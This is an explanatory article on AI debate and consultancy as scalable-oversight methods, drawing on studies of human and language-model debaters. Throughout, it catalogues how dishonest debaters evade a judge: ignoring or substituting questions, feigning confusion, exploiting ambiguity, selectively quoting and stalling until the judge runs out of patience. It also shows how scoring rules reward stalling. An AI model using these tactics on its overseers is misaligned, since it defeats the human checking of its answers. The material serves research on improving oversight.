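# Evasion, stalling and non-answers by debaters under questioning

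## Debate, consultancy and the questions a judge can ask

Debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check their work. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks one. Researchers treat it as an approach to scalable oversight, the problem of how a weak overseer can supervise a stronger system. The idea dates from 2018, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper that proposes new rules for debate, still counts it among the primary approaches to the problem.

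The judge is roughly like a juror listening to rival expert witnesses, who can't redo the laboratory work but can notice which expert has trouble answering questions. A debater defending a false answer can often avoid that trouble without lying outright, by changing the subject, answering vaguely, claiming not to understand, or talking until time runs out. It is hard to say how much a judge should hold such replies against a debater, because an honest debater sometimes has no clear answer either.

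### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game between two debaters. Both see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which a human judge decides who won. Because one debater's gain is the other's loss, neither has a reason to help the other hide anything. AI systems would learn the game by playing against copies of themselves. The approach depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

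"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of argument down to something the judge can check, without listing every consideration for and against Alaska. A debater who abandons that line partway loses, as Alice would if she suddenly proposed Hawaii.

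Following a single line saves a lot of work, as a small version of another of their examples shows. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. The judge can add and can check whether a particular number is prime, but can't count the whole range. So Alice has to say how many primes there are up to 8 and how many from 9 to 16. Her two figures must add up to seven, so at least one is false, and Bob, who knows the true counts, says which. Alice then splits that half the same way. After four splits, she is claiming that a single number, perhaps 15, is prime, and the judge can check this by dividing it by three. Doubling the range adds only one split, so the method works even for ranges no judge could count.

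Suppose that at the second split Alice doesn't give her two figures, and instead says that primes thin out irregularly and that dividing the range is a misleading way to look at them. Bob can't name the false half, because Alice hasn't committed to a figure for either half. If the judge is an algorithm, as in the mathematical version of the proposal, the rules can count a missing figure as a loss. In a debate conducted in English, the judge has to decide whether Alice has refused to answer or has made a fair objection to the question, and the judge is less able to tell than either debater. Bob knows which step is false but can't get the judge to examine it. If Alice can get away with this, lying is no longer harder than refuting a lie, and the case for debate loses its main premise. Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem in early debates over physics puzzles.

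One of the 2018 rules makes the judge's task a little harder still. In competitive debating, a team loses credit for every opposing argument it fails to answer. Irving and colleagues wanted it to be enough to expose a flaw in *one* of the opponent's arguments, since otherwise the debate would have to cover every branch. A debater may therefore leave points unanswered without breaking the rules.

### A judge who has not read the story

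To test debate, experimenters need questions whose answers they know but the judge can't work out. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues took questions about old science-fiction stories, each about 28,000 characters long, from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long passages. They kept only questions that most annotators got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and every annotator got right with unlimited time. The debaters read the whole story, but the judge never sees it, and general knowledge is almost no help because the story is fiction.

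Each question comes with two answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and each debater gets one at random. The *honest debater* is the one who gets the correct answer, and the *dishonest debater* is the one who gets the wrong answer. These terms describe only the assignment. An honest debater can misread the story or overstate a point, and a dishonest one will say many true things. In the 2018 proposal, debaters choose their own answers and may even agree, whereas assigning the answers guarantees that every debate has a right side and a wrong side.

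The judge opens by stating a *credence*, the probability the judge assigns to each answer. Both debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's, and then the judge and debaters take turns until the judge ends the debate. Each turn is limited to 750 characters. The judge can use a turn to ask questions, explain how the argument looks so far, or tell a debater what still needs proving. The judge also restates the credence each turn, and the debaters can see it. Each further round slightly lowers the judge's score. The judge receives the debaters' speeches in pairs, because dishonest debaters often take longer to write and the delay would give them away.

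Up to 250 characters of a debater's turn may be *certified quotes*, passages that the system has checked word for word against the story and highlights in yellow. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same device with language models as debaters. Software tags every quotation as verified or unverified, and the judge is instructed to trust only the verified ones. Debate needs some check of this kind because, as Irving and colleagues put it, there is no use in debating how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin. But certification shows only that the wording is accurate. The debater still chooses the passage, and the text just before and after it stays hidden unless somebody asks. Even if both debaters use their full allowance, a round reveals less than 2% of an average story.

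In a transcript that Michael and colleagues published, a judge had to ask a debater twice for the same passage. The debate was about "The Cool War", a story in which a Russian spy named Pashkov sells small arms to some Cubans. The question was whether he wants them as scapegoats or wants them to make trouble for the Americans. The judge asked the debater defending the second answer to quote the passage about the sale in full. The debater replied with remarks about the Cold War and a quotation from elsewhere in the scene. The judge asked again, adding that no other evidence mattered at this point. This time the debater explained that the passage was longer than the quote limit and quoted parts of it. The limit was real, but the first reply could have been a dodge or an oversight, and a judge reading it had no sure way to tell which.

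The rules also set no penalty for dodging a question, so judges decide how much weight to give it. Michael and colleagues read the original proposal as requiring judges to vote automatically against a debater caught in a lie. They dropped this rule because honest debaters make mistakes too, and asked judges only how probable it was that each answer was the one the question writer had marked correct.

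### Questions from the judge and questions from the opponent

Khan and colleagues ran debates under two protocols. In the *static* protocol, the debaters argue for a fixed number of rounds (three in this study) and the judge reads the finished transcript. In the *interactive* protocol, the judge may comment after each round, ask for clarification and question either debater. Michael and colleagues adopted an interactive format after piloting debates without interaction. In those pilots, debaters couldn't always tell whether they had dealt with a point, opponents could bait them into arguing it again, and judges had basic confusions that nobody cleared up.

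In a static debate, only the opponent can ask questions. The opponent has read the story and knows where the false answer is weakest, so these questions tend to be relevant, but nobody has to answer them. Under the rules that Michael and colleagues wrote for AI debaters, a debater may concede an objection, contest it or ignore it, and the other side can only raise it again. Debaters have good reason to attend to a judge's questions, because the judge's credence decides the result, but a judge who hasn't read the story must guess what to ask. The opponent and the judge can make up for each other's limits if the opponent points out that a reply missed the question and the judge then repeats it. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this line of research, suggests a similar norm, in which judges credit only debaters who argue in good faith by the judge's rules, and the opposing debater helps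 to enforce those rules.

If debaters were perfect, a judge could also learn from what they left unanswered. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two people argue over whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. The judge can't see the photograph, and each debater may reveal one pixel of it. If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel, Bob can win by revealing it, so if he doesn't, the judge can infer that she told the truth. Michael and colleagues treat this inference as a goal to work towards as debaters improve. Real debaters sometimes leave a point unanswered because the answer would hurt them, and sometimes because they overlooked it or reached the character limit.

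### Consultancy

*Consultancy* is debate without the opponent. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer, which is correct half the time. The judge doesn't know whether it is correct, and asks questions until ready to decide. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as the baseline for debate, and doubled the consultant's length and quote limits so that a round could contain as much argument and evidence as one with two debaters. Khan and colleagues likewise capped both debate and consultancy transcripts at 900 words. Because the limits match, the opponent's presence is the most likely reason if judges do better with debate.

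Consultancy also stands in for a common way of training AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and the model learns to produce outputs they rate highly. If the raters can't tell a true answer from a plausible one, the model learns to *sound* truthful. Consultancy is meant as the worst case of this. A non-expert faces an expert who, half the time, has been told to mislead.

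That may be too harsh a baseline, since an ordinary assistant doesn't choose its answers at random. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) drops the forced advocacy of false answers, on the grounds that it weakens consultancy and muddies the comparison. This seems right for estimating how much debate would help in practice, but the harsh version is more useful for studying evasion, because it leaves the judge with someone who has something to hide and nobody else to point out when a reply misses the question. The consultant's replies also influence what the judge thinks to ask next. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) addresses this problem by requiring its error guarantees to hold however earlier answers have steered the conversation.

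### Four replies to one question

In a hypothetical story, Mara, an engineer on a mining station, shuts off an air pump. The debaters disagree about whether she meant to save the crew or to ruin the company. The judge asks whether Mara had read the pressure gauge before she shut off the pump. A debater might give any of these four replies.

| Kind of reply | What the debater writes |
| --- | --- |
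| Straight answer | Yes. She checks it on her way in: "The needle stood at nine." |
| Evasion | Mara had hated the company for years, and the shutdown cost it a fortune. That's the real issue. |
| Stall | Which gauge? The station has several. I'd have to explain the layout first, so I'll come to this next round. |
| Honest hedge | Probably. The text never says she looked, but she was standing in front of it, and later she tells the captain the reading. |

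The evasion and the stall are both *non-answers*, replies that don't supply what the question asked for, whatever the reason. *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), an entry in a competition to classify politicians' replies to interviewers, uses a list of reply types that includes several non-answers, such as ignoring the question, starting on topic and sliding off it, declining to answer, claiming ignorance and asking for clarification. The list also includes replies that give only part of the information, which fall between answers and non-answers, and replies that give all of it without stating it outright, which are answers.

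An *evasion* is a non-answer meant to keep the questioner from learning something, so calling a reply evasive makes a claim about motive. Clayman (2001), in *Answers and evasions*, a study of broadcast news interviews, notes that the word implies moral impropriety and reserves it for replies that the participants treat as inadequate. A reply can also look evasive before it is finished. In one of Clayman's examples, an interviewer asks a conservative politician about the attractions of making unemployed people work for their benefits, and the politician spends three sentences on the faults of the alternatives before getting to the attractions. A listener who stopped after two sentences would have heard an evasion. A debater limited to 750 characters can run out of room halfway through such an answer. Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 6*, the organisers' account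 of the competition, caution that their labels describe replies and don't show whether a speaker is truthful or deceptive.

*Stalling* means using up turns, words or the judge's patience so that the debate never reaches a damaging point. A single stalling reply can look reasonable, since the station may really have several gauges. But a debater who uses one round of a three-round debate to ask what the question means has used up a third of the time. A debater can also stall without giving any non-answers, by replying truthfully and at length to every minor question until the judge gives up.

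A *hedge* is a qualification that lowers the stated certainty of a claim, such as "probably" or "the text does not say". The debater's reply about Mara answers the question, and its hedge shows the judge how far to trust the answer. If the debater had written only "the text does not say", the reply would have been a non-answer, though possibly an accurate one. A dishonest debater who knew of a sentence describing Mara at the gauge could write the same words. Certified quotes are little help here, because a short quote can show that something is in the story but can't show that something is missing from it.

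Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward debaters for admitting ignorance, but only if the debaters could successfully argue that it was justified. Without that condition, a debater could answer any question by pleading ignorance. In the story debates, a judge who hears "the text does not say" can ask for the passages where the information should be, or wait to see whether the opponent quotes a sentence that supplies it. The second option is not available in a consultancy, which has no opponent.

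## The ways a debater avoids a question

### The 2019 physics debates

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team at OpenAI tested debate in the second half of 2019 on puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. In one puzzle, the reader has to say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The honest debater stayed truthful throughout the debates. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

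The water level stays the same. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, and ice melts into exactly that weight of water, which fills the space the ice had taken up. A bubble makes no real difference, because air weighs almost nothing.

In one debate about icebergs, the honest debater tried to lead the opponent in steps to the conclusion that trapped air does not change the water level when the ice melts. After the two had agreed on a simpler case, the honest debater asked whether the level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly and its density varied. If the opponent said yes, it would be hard to claim later that trapped air changes the level, since a bubble is only a region of very low density. If the opponent said no, it would have to defend a false claim narrow enough for the judge to examine.

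The dishonest debater said neither, and instead asked what the honest debater meant by "the density varying" and whether the overall density stayed constant. They then asked why the honest debater had given the same answer for "A and W" (apparently the bergs containing air and water) when their densities differed. According to Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater was only pretending not to understand in order to stall, and added the new question to gain control of the debate.

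The request for clarification works because it sounds careful. The water level stays the same whether the berg's overall density stays constant or changes, so the distinction, though real, can't affect the answer. A physicist would see this quickly, but the judge sees a debater asking for precision and now has two open questions to follow instead of one.

Exchanges like this were common while debaters could write whatever they liked. Dishonest debaters often ignored questions or called them too vague to answer, and judges struggled to track which objections the debaters had answered. The team worried that its first judges, workers from the online task marketplace Mechanical Turk, were rushing, so it switched to better judges who could interact with the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very able and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Barnes and colleagues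 give good evidence that evasion can defeat a careful judge, but only weak evidence of how often it does, because they don't report how often each move succeeded.

Barnes later told Filan, who hosts a podcast about AI alignment, that closer reading wouldn't have solved the problem. If two physicists each say the other's argument has a flaw, a listener who doesn't know the physics can't tell which flaw to ask about.

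The team then tried stricter formats, in which the debaters set out short claims, picked one disputed claim and argued only about that. This made questions harder to ignore, and dishonest debaters turned to ambiguity. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If the opponent denied that displacement increases, "the iceberg" meant only the ice, which does sink lower. If the opponent denied that the water would spill, "the iceberg" meant the ice and the air together. Each reply was defensible on its own, and the honest debater had very little space to explain that they were inconsistent. Judges couldn't simply vote against whoever was ambiguous, because honest debaters writing under the same limits were ambiguous too.

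### Eight moves and how to expose them

**Ignoring the question** takes up no characters, so the debater can use the whole turn for their own case, and a judge with a lot to follow may forget what they asked. It is riskier when the judge has asked for only one thing. In a story debate about "The Princess and the Physicist", the dishonest debater claimed that the royal family were the last surviving members of a people called the Uxen. When the judge asked for evidence about the royal family, the debater asked the judge to vote for them because it would make them happy. The judge's credence in the correct answer rose from 75% to 99%. The judge wasn't quite treating the missing evidence as proof, though. The judge complained that the debate had taken too long and that the debater's emojis were annoying, and was willing to vote against the debater even if that debater turned out to be the honest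 one.

An opponent can expose the evasion by repeating the question and pointing out that it is still unanswered, though this uses part of the opponent's own turn. The opponent may also do the same thing. Michael and colleagues found that in 21% of the human debates in which the judge chose wrongly, the honest debater had failed to respond to the other side.

**Answering a nearby question** is harder to spot. *Evasion In Question-Answer Argumentation* (1998) contrasts openly opting out, for instance by saying "No comment", with giving an evasive answer, which withholds the same information without making it obvious. In a debate about "Cosmic Yo-Yo", the dishonest debater said that Starre, a character who had claimed an asteroid, was lying about her legal right to it, and that her grandfather had bought it for her. The judge asked for evidence of the lie and of the purchase. The debater replied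 that Starre wanted to avoid a wedding her grandfather had planned on the asteroid, which would give her a motive to lie, and that other rich men had held weddings on asteroids before him. The judge noticed that none of this showed a lie or a purchase, and went from 91% to 99% confidence in the correct answer.

A debater who answers a nearby question gets credit for being responsive, and the judges in this study had to remind themselves not to believe someone merely for engaging with their questions. But the opponent can compare the answer with the original question. In a debate about a story called "Lex", the judge asked for quotes showing that an engineer ran a factory. The language model defending that answer replied that the factory's owner *was* an engineer, and quoted him on how he had started the business. An opponent can point out in one sentence that this is about the owner's profession,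 when the judge had asked who runs the factory. In both debates the judge noticed the substitution without help. Judges who miss a substitution don't mention it, so judges' published comments make substitutions look easier to catch than they are.

**Professing not to understand** gains the debater a turn and makes the questioner rephrase. It can also backfire, because the debater is supposed to be the expert, and an expert who can't follow a simple question looks either incompetent or insincere. But the judge has to know that the question is simple, and in the iceberg debate the judge probably didn't. The honest debater could have answered, "Take it either way. Does the level change in either case?" This grants the request for clarification, so if the dishonest debater still doesn't answer, they can't blame the wording.

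**Calling the question badly specified** goes further, because the debater no longer promises to answer once the wording improves. The complaint is often partly true. Barnes and colleagues found that a phrase as plain as "the displacement due to the iceberg" had many reasonable readings, some of which changed whether a statement was correct. They suggest rephrasing the question to meet the debater's objection, then quoting the refusal to the judge if the debater still won't answer.

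They also point out that rejecting a question's framing has a drawback the debater may not notice at first. Suppose the opponent asks whether some claim is true, and the debater replies that it is framed wrongly and is neither true nor false. If the debater relies on the same claim three turns later, the opponent can quote that reply. A debater who rejects every framing is hard to refute but has few claims left to build an argument from. Quoting an earlier reply only works if somebody remembers it, which is partly why the team later let debaters cross-examine saved copies of their opponents.

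A dishonest debater can avoid a question by **replying with a counter-question**. If the honest debater answers it, the debate moves to a subject the dishonest debater chose. If they don't, both sides have left a question unanswered, and the judge may count them as equal. But the dishonest debater can't control the answer. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater could have replied that both bergs float and that a floating object displaces its own weight whatever its density. That one sentence would also have answered the question the dishonest debater had avoided. Counter-questions work better when the true answer is long. The honest debater then does better to say that the earlier question comes first and promise to answer the counter-question afterwards.

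**Repeating one's strongest point** was common in the physics debates. Barnes and colleagues describe debaters often just restating the most compelling part of their case in slightly different words. This keeps the debater's best material in front of the judge and gives the opponent nothing new to attack, though an attentive judge may notice that the debater has added nothing. In the "Cosmic Yo-Yo" debate, the dishonest debater called it "abundantly clear" that the grandfather had bought the asteroid, and the judge replied that it wasn't clear at all, because the debater had offered no evidence. If the repeated point is true, the opponent does better to grant it and show that it doesn't settle the question, because denying it only keeps the judge's attention on it.

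**Giving a stock reply** means using a prepared sentence that would fit almost any question. Clayman reports that during a commercial break, a media adviser told Bill Clinton's running mate that if interviewers asked about abortion, he should just say he wanted to talk about the new direction in which he and Clinton would take the country. Debaters arguing over old stories also have stock replies. In a debate about "Jupiter's Joke", the dishonest debater claimed that scorpion-like aliens were planning to rob the hero and hold him for ransom. When the judge asked for evidence of the plan, the debater said there was no direct evidence "because the story is cut off too early", and offered signs that the aliens were fierce and fond of jewels.

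The story really was cut off, so this stock reply is plausible, but a debater could use it to defend nearly any claim about how the story ends. A debater who uses it also concedes that the evidence is missing. The honest debater did say that there was no evidence of a ransom, but only at the very end of a turn that began by correcting their own mistake about where some emeralds were. By then the judge had decided that the honest debater had lied twice. The reply worked because the honest debater's errors were easier to see than the gap in the evidence, and the judge put 90% on the wrong answer.

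**Giving a partial answer and blaming the length limit** is the most cooperative of these moves. The excuse is usually true, but the debater chooses which part of the answer to give. The opponent or the judge can check whether the missing words would have fitted within the limit. In the transcripts that Michael and colleagues published, every certified quote is numbered to show its position in the story, so anyone can see where the gaps are.

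In a consultancy about "Muck Man", a story in which convicts become "changelings" by letting doctors adapt their bodies for work on other planets, the consultant argued that the main benefit was superhuman powers. The consultant had already said there wasn't enough space when the judge asked for all the text between two numbered positions, and then quoted only the beginning and end of it. When the judge asked for the rest, the missing words were "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". They would have taken 43 characters, and the consultant had left well over 100 of the 500 characters allowed for quotes unused. The judge's credence in the consultant's answer fell from 65% to 40% after the incomplete quotation, and to 10% after the missing words were supplied. At the end, the judge said that "dodginess around the quotes" hadn't helped.

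### "The Cool War", turn by turn

The debate about "The Cool War", in which the judge asked twice for the same passage, combines several of these moves. The honest debater argued that Pashkov, the Russian spy, wanted the Cubans as scapegoats, while the dishonest debater argued that he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans. The judge began by giving each answer a 50% chance of being correct.

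In the opening statements, the honest debater quoted a report that two Cuban agents had been arrested with small arms, and the agents' complaint that "a fat little Russian" had framed them. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States", and a slightly later line in which the Cubans say what ammunition they need. The judge's credence in the correct answer fell to 30%, because the judge thought the honest debater's evidence hadn't mentioned arms. The judge asked the dishonest debater whether they agreed with their opponent's account of the story, and asked for the whole section containing the dishonest debater's two quotes.

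The dishonest debater replied that they were "a little confused" about why the opponent had mentioned an ambulance. They then repeated their strongest point, that Russia was arming the Cubans against the United States. They also quoted another passage from the scene, in which Pashkov accepts some cigars and jokes about retiring dictators to Siberia, instead of the one the judge wanted. The honest debater explained that Pashkov uses the ambulance to change places with an American colonel in a hospital. They also noted that the dishonest debater's quotes proved only that Pashkov sold arms, which the question already assumed.

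The judge's credence in the correct answer rose to 60%. The judge attributed this to having misread the opening statements, in which both debaters had mentioned arms after all. Some of the rise must come from correcting that mistake. Some may also be a penalty for evasion, but the transcript gives no way to separate the two effects.

The judge then repeated the request, and added that the honest debater would win if the conversation was part of an attempt to frame the Cubans. The honest debater quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice "he had lifted from the Cubans" in a stolen car, and another in which somebody reports finding it. The dishonest debater said that the passage was 429 words long and the quote limit was 250, though both numbers must be characters, and quoted as much as would fit. In the quoted part, Pashkov sits down at the Cubans' table, rests his elbow on an invoice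 and slips it into his pocket, which confirmed the honest debater's account of where the invoice came from. The judge went to 99% and ended the debate.

The length limit excuses the dishonest debater's second reply better than the first. The judge asked twice, and two turns of 250 characters had room for the whole 429-character passage, but the debater used the first turn on the cigars. It's still not certain that they were hiding anything. Their opening quotes come from before and after the sentence about the invoice and leave it out, but a debater short of space might well skip a description of a man sitting down.

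The judge explained the final vote by saying that the honest debater's evidence came from later in the story and that the dishonest debater "hasn't contested any of it". The explanation did not mention the delay over the quotation. The evidence and the lack of any reply to it seem to have mattered more than the delay. In a consultancy on the same question, where no opponent could bring up the stolen car, the judge chose the wrong answer.

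### Politicians' non-replies and debaters'

Psychologists had already catalogued most of these moves in politicians. In 1993, Peter Bull and K. Mayer published a typology of the ways politicians fail to answer interviewers, based on interviews with Margaret Thatcher and Neil Kinnock during the 1987 British general election. In *Communicative strategies of politicians in interaction* (2012), Lokajová applied a version with twelve main headings and many subtypes to five interviews with American politicians. Most of the headings have a counterpart in debate.

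| Bull and Mayer's type | What happens to it in debate |
| --- | --- |
| Ignoring the question, or acknowledging it and moving on | Ignoring recurs, especially when the judge has many points to follow |
| Questioning the question, by asking for clarification or handing it back | Recurs; the iceberg reply is an example |
| Attacking the question, for instance as hypothetical or based on a false premise | Recurs as the complaint that a question is vague or wrongly framed |
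| Attacking the interviewer | Mostly turns into attacks on the opponent |
| Declining to answer | Recurs as a claim that the evidence is missing; open refusal has little use |
| Making a political point | Turns into restating one's case or attacking the other answer |
| Giving an incomplete reply | Recurs, with the character limit as an excuse |
| Repeating an earlier answer, or claiming to have answered already | Recurs, but the judge can look back and check |
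| Apologising, or asking for the right to speak | Has little use in written turns |

The types of evasion that drop out depend on features of an interview that a written debate lacks. A politician may refuse to discuss a confidential matter, and viewers may accept that as a good reason. A debater owes no secrecy to the characters in a science-fiction story, so openly refusing to answer would look like an admission. A politician can also complain that the interviewer won't let them finish. Nobody can interrupt a written turn, so debaters instead give the character limit as their reason for stopping halfway.

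Attacking the questioner is also riskier for a debater than for a politician. A politician can attack an interviewer to impress the viewers, but a debater's questioner is the judge, who decides who wins. In the "Cool War" debate, however, the sharpest remark to the judge, "Judge are u serious?", came from the honest debater, who was right that the judge had overlooked the evidence. A judge who treated rudeness under questioning as a sign of dishonesty would have made that mistake worse.

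Bull (2003), in *Slippery politicians?*, found that British party leaders gave direct answers to an average of only 46% of questions in 33 televised interviews. Bull counted a response as a reply only if it gave the information the question asked for, and as a non-reply only if it gave none of it, so the other 54% weren't all non-replies. Bull (1994), in *On identifying questions, replies, and non-replies in political interviews*, argued that responses lie on a continuum and that a large proportion fall between replies and non-replies. The half-quoted passages in "Muck Man" and "The Cool War" also fall in between. A judge who sorts every response into "answered" or "dodged" will misjudge replies like these, which supply real evidence but leave some out.

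In a series of articles on equivocation, Bott describes a category that Bull later added to the list after studying interviews with Theresa May, who often gave a non-specific response to a specific question. Such a response seems relevant but lacks the detail the interviewer asked for. Bott also quotes John Major's reply to an interviewer who suggested that rooming houses in Brixton and Downing Street were perhaps not so far apart after all. Major said they were about four miles apart as the crow flies. His evasion is obvious, but a listener has to remember exactly what the question asked for to catch May's kind, which appears in both "Cosmic Yo-Yo" and "Lex".

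Bull also asks whether interviewers bring some of this evasion on themselves by asking slippery questions. The same could happen in debate, because debaters choose questions that will trap their opponents. The iceberg question was a fair trap, since a debater defending the truth could have given a true answer. A dishonest debater can set an unfair trap by building a false assumption into the question, and the honest debater then has to ask "What do you mean by that?", just as an evader would.

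## Stalling and the price of asking again

The usual remedy for a non-answer is to ask again, which uses up one of the judge's rounds. A debater who stalls can therefore escape a damaging point without winning the argument about it, if the judge decides that one more request isn't worth making.

In the story debates it is possible to calculate what a request is worth, because Michael and colleagues put a price on each round. They scored judges by the rule

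S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the judge's final credence in the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The first term, measured in bits, is zero for a judge who is certain and right, and −1 for a judge at 50%. It falls steeply for confident mistakes, so a judge who puts 99% on the wrong answer gets −6.64. Judges do best on average by stating what they really believe. The second term takes off a twentieth of a bit for each round. Without it, a judge could keep going until the debaters had quoted the whole story, and the experiment would no longer test whether debate helps somebody who hasn't read it.

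### When another round is worth buying

Suppose a judge has credence q in one of the answers. If the judge stops now, the score to expect, before the penalty, is q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). With the sign reversed, this is the *entropy* H(q), a standard measure of uncertainty. It is 1 bit at 50%, 0.47 bits at 90%, and zero at certainty. Continuing costs 0.05 and leaves the judge with some new credence q′. Another round is therefore worth buying when

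H(q) − (expected value of H(q′)) > 0.05

or, in words, when the judge expects it to remove more than 0.05 bits of uncertainty. The number of rounds already played drops out, because the judge has paid for those either way.

For a judge at 50% confidence, another round is worthwhile if it will move them to about 63% in favour of either answer. Michael and colleagues reckoned that at 90%, a rise of only two percentage points would justify another round. That is right if the rise is certain, but a judge who is sure of reaching 92% in the next round should be at 92% already. A real round can raise or lower the judge's confidence. If a judge at 90% has a four in five chance of moving to 95% and a one in five chance of falling to 70%, the expected gain is 0.064 bits and the judge should continue. If the two outcomes are 94% and 74%, the gain is 0.042 bits and the judge should stop.

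A judge loses 0.05 on each empty reply and becomes no less uncertain. Five empty replies lose the judge 0.25, which is a quarter of what a judge at 50% could gain by learning the answer for certain, and more than half of what a judge at 90% could gain. Under the rule, a judge at 50% should still repeat a question that would settle the debate if there is more than a 5% chance that the debater will answer it next time. For a judge at 90%, the chance has to be more than about 11%.

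A judge who hasn't read the story seldom knows which questions are decisive. If an answer would only move the judge from 50% to 70%, asking again makes sense only if the chance of getting that answer is at least 42%. A staller can therefore gain by making the question look unimportant or an answer look unlikely.

In the "Muck Man" consultancy, the consultant left out the words "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". The exchange shows how long a judge may have to keep asking before it helps. The table gives the score the judge would have received by stopping after each reply, counting each reply as one round.

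| Stopping after | Credence in the correct answer | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No replies | 55% | −0.86 |
| Reply 1 | 40% | −1.37 |
| Reply 2 | 50% | −1.10 |
| Reply 3 | 30% | −1.89 |
| Reply 4 | 45% | −1.35 |
| Reply 5 | 25% | −2.25 |
| Reply 6 | 35% | −1.81 |
| Reply 7 | 60% | −1.09 |
| Reply 8 | 90% | −0.55 |
| Reply 9 (actual end) | 90% | −0.60 |

Through the consultant's first seven replies, the judge was worse off than if there had been no questions at all. The eighth reply supplied the missing words. After the fifth, the judge had apologised to the consultant, saying "Sorry for dragging this on". The judge evidently felt that asking again was an imposition, even though the consultant kept leaving things out.

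The consultancy on "The Cool War" ran to eleven replies, and the judge still finished with only 40% on the correct answer, for a score of −1.87, including a 0.55 penalty for length. At one point the consultant broke off a quotation about the Cubans' arrest, explaining that they had run out of quote space and could continue next turn. A line or two later in the story, the Cubans complain that a Russian framed them. The judge asked for a plot summary instead, and the consultant never returned to the passage. The consultant may have forgotten, but the effect was the same as a successful stall.

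### What the debaters pay

Each debater's score is log₂ of the judge's final credence in that debater's answer, with no penalty for extra rounds. Michael and colleagues left out a penalty because, with one, a debater who expected to lose might try to lose faster, perhaps by arguing badly on purpose. They expected the judge's limited patience to keep debaters concise.

That works for a debater who wants the judge to hear more. A debater facing a damaging question would rather use up the judge's patience. If they answer and the judge goes to 99% against them, they score −6.64. If the judge gives up at 50%, they score −1. A successful stall can therefore gain the debater more than five bits, while the judge is penalized 0.05 for each attempt to get an answer.

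### What a round was worth in practice

In the human debates, an average round gave the judge 0.09 bits of information, nearly twice the scoring penalty for a round. Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average, and judges scored −0.89. In human consultancies, a round gave only 0.01 bits, sessions lasted 4.0 rounds, and judges scored −1.24. A judge who stated 50% at the start and ended the session there would have scored −1, which Michael and colleagues compare to flipping a coin.

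Consultancy scores were low mainly because judges were sometimes very confident and wrong, which logarithmic scoring penalises heavily, rather than because of stalling. The penalty for four rounds was at most 0.20, and without it the average would still have been about −1.04. Judges chose the correct answer in 74% of consultancies, well above chance. Moves towards the wrong answer also lower the information figure, because they count as negative information. A value near zero can therefore mean that judges learned nothing, or that what they learned in some consultancies offset how badly others misled them. Long consultancies also had causes besides stalling, such as the judge having to find the evidence for the other answer without an opponent's help.

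The comparison shows that asking again is much more worthwhile when there is an opponent, but not how many of the consultants' replies were stalls.

### Whom a delay helps

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model in which stalling works even though nobody says anything false. The model's world is a long list of facts, some of which determine the right answer. Each debater reveals one fact per turn. The judge updates correctly on each fact but stops the debate after a fixed number of turns. If each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant facts, an honest debater can reveal them all and the judge gets the right answer. If there is even one more relevant fact than each debater has turns, the judge can end up completely wrong.

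A dishonest debater can create more facts to cover than there are turns to cover them by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely fix. In the story about Mara and the air pump, the dishonest debater might quote a mechanic who calls the pressure gauge faulty. The honest debater then has to use a turn to quote the line in which the mechanic replaces it. After both quotations, the judge believes what they believed before, but the debate has one fewer round left. In a harsher version of the model, one problem takes several turns to answer. The dishonest debater keeps raising such problems until, as Kovařík and Carey put it, the judge "runs out of patience" and goes with a surface impression of the topic.

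Stalling helps only the side that the judge's first impression favours. Suppose the judge leans 70% towards the false answer before hearing any evidence. If the dishonest debater can keep the relevant facts out until time runs out, the judge still leans 70% that way and picks the false answer. If the judge had leaned 70% towards the true answer, the same stalling would have produced a correct verdict. A problem raised in the last turn is different, because the opponent has no turn left to give the fix and the judge is left believing the problem is real. Kovařík and Carey treat this as a last-mover advantage, and suggest randomising the order of speeches or making them simultaneous.

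In 91% of the story debates, judges started between 45% and 55%, so they had almost no first impression to fall back on. A dishonest debater who wanted to stall first had to create a favourable impression, usually in the opening statement. In the "Cool War" debate, the judge was at 30% for the correct answer after the opening statements, and a judge who gave up then would have chosen the wrong one. Once the judge reached 60% for the correct answer, further delay could only hurt the dishonest debater. A debater who is behind needs something to change, and Kovařík and Carey expect such debaters to complicate the argument on purpose, as losing players sometimes do in the board game Go. A debater who is ahead has the same reason to stall, whether honest or dishonest.

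The model uses a simplified judge who takes each fact at face value and doesn't consider why a debater raised it. A human judge may notice that a debater keeps raising problems that turn out to have fixes, and start to discount the problems that debater raises. Kovařík and Carey also suggest a separate debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but note that this could be harder to judge than the original question.

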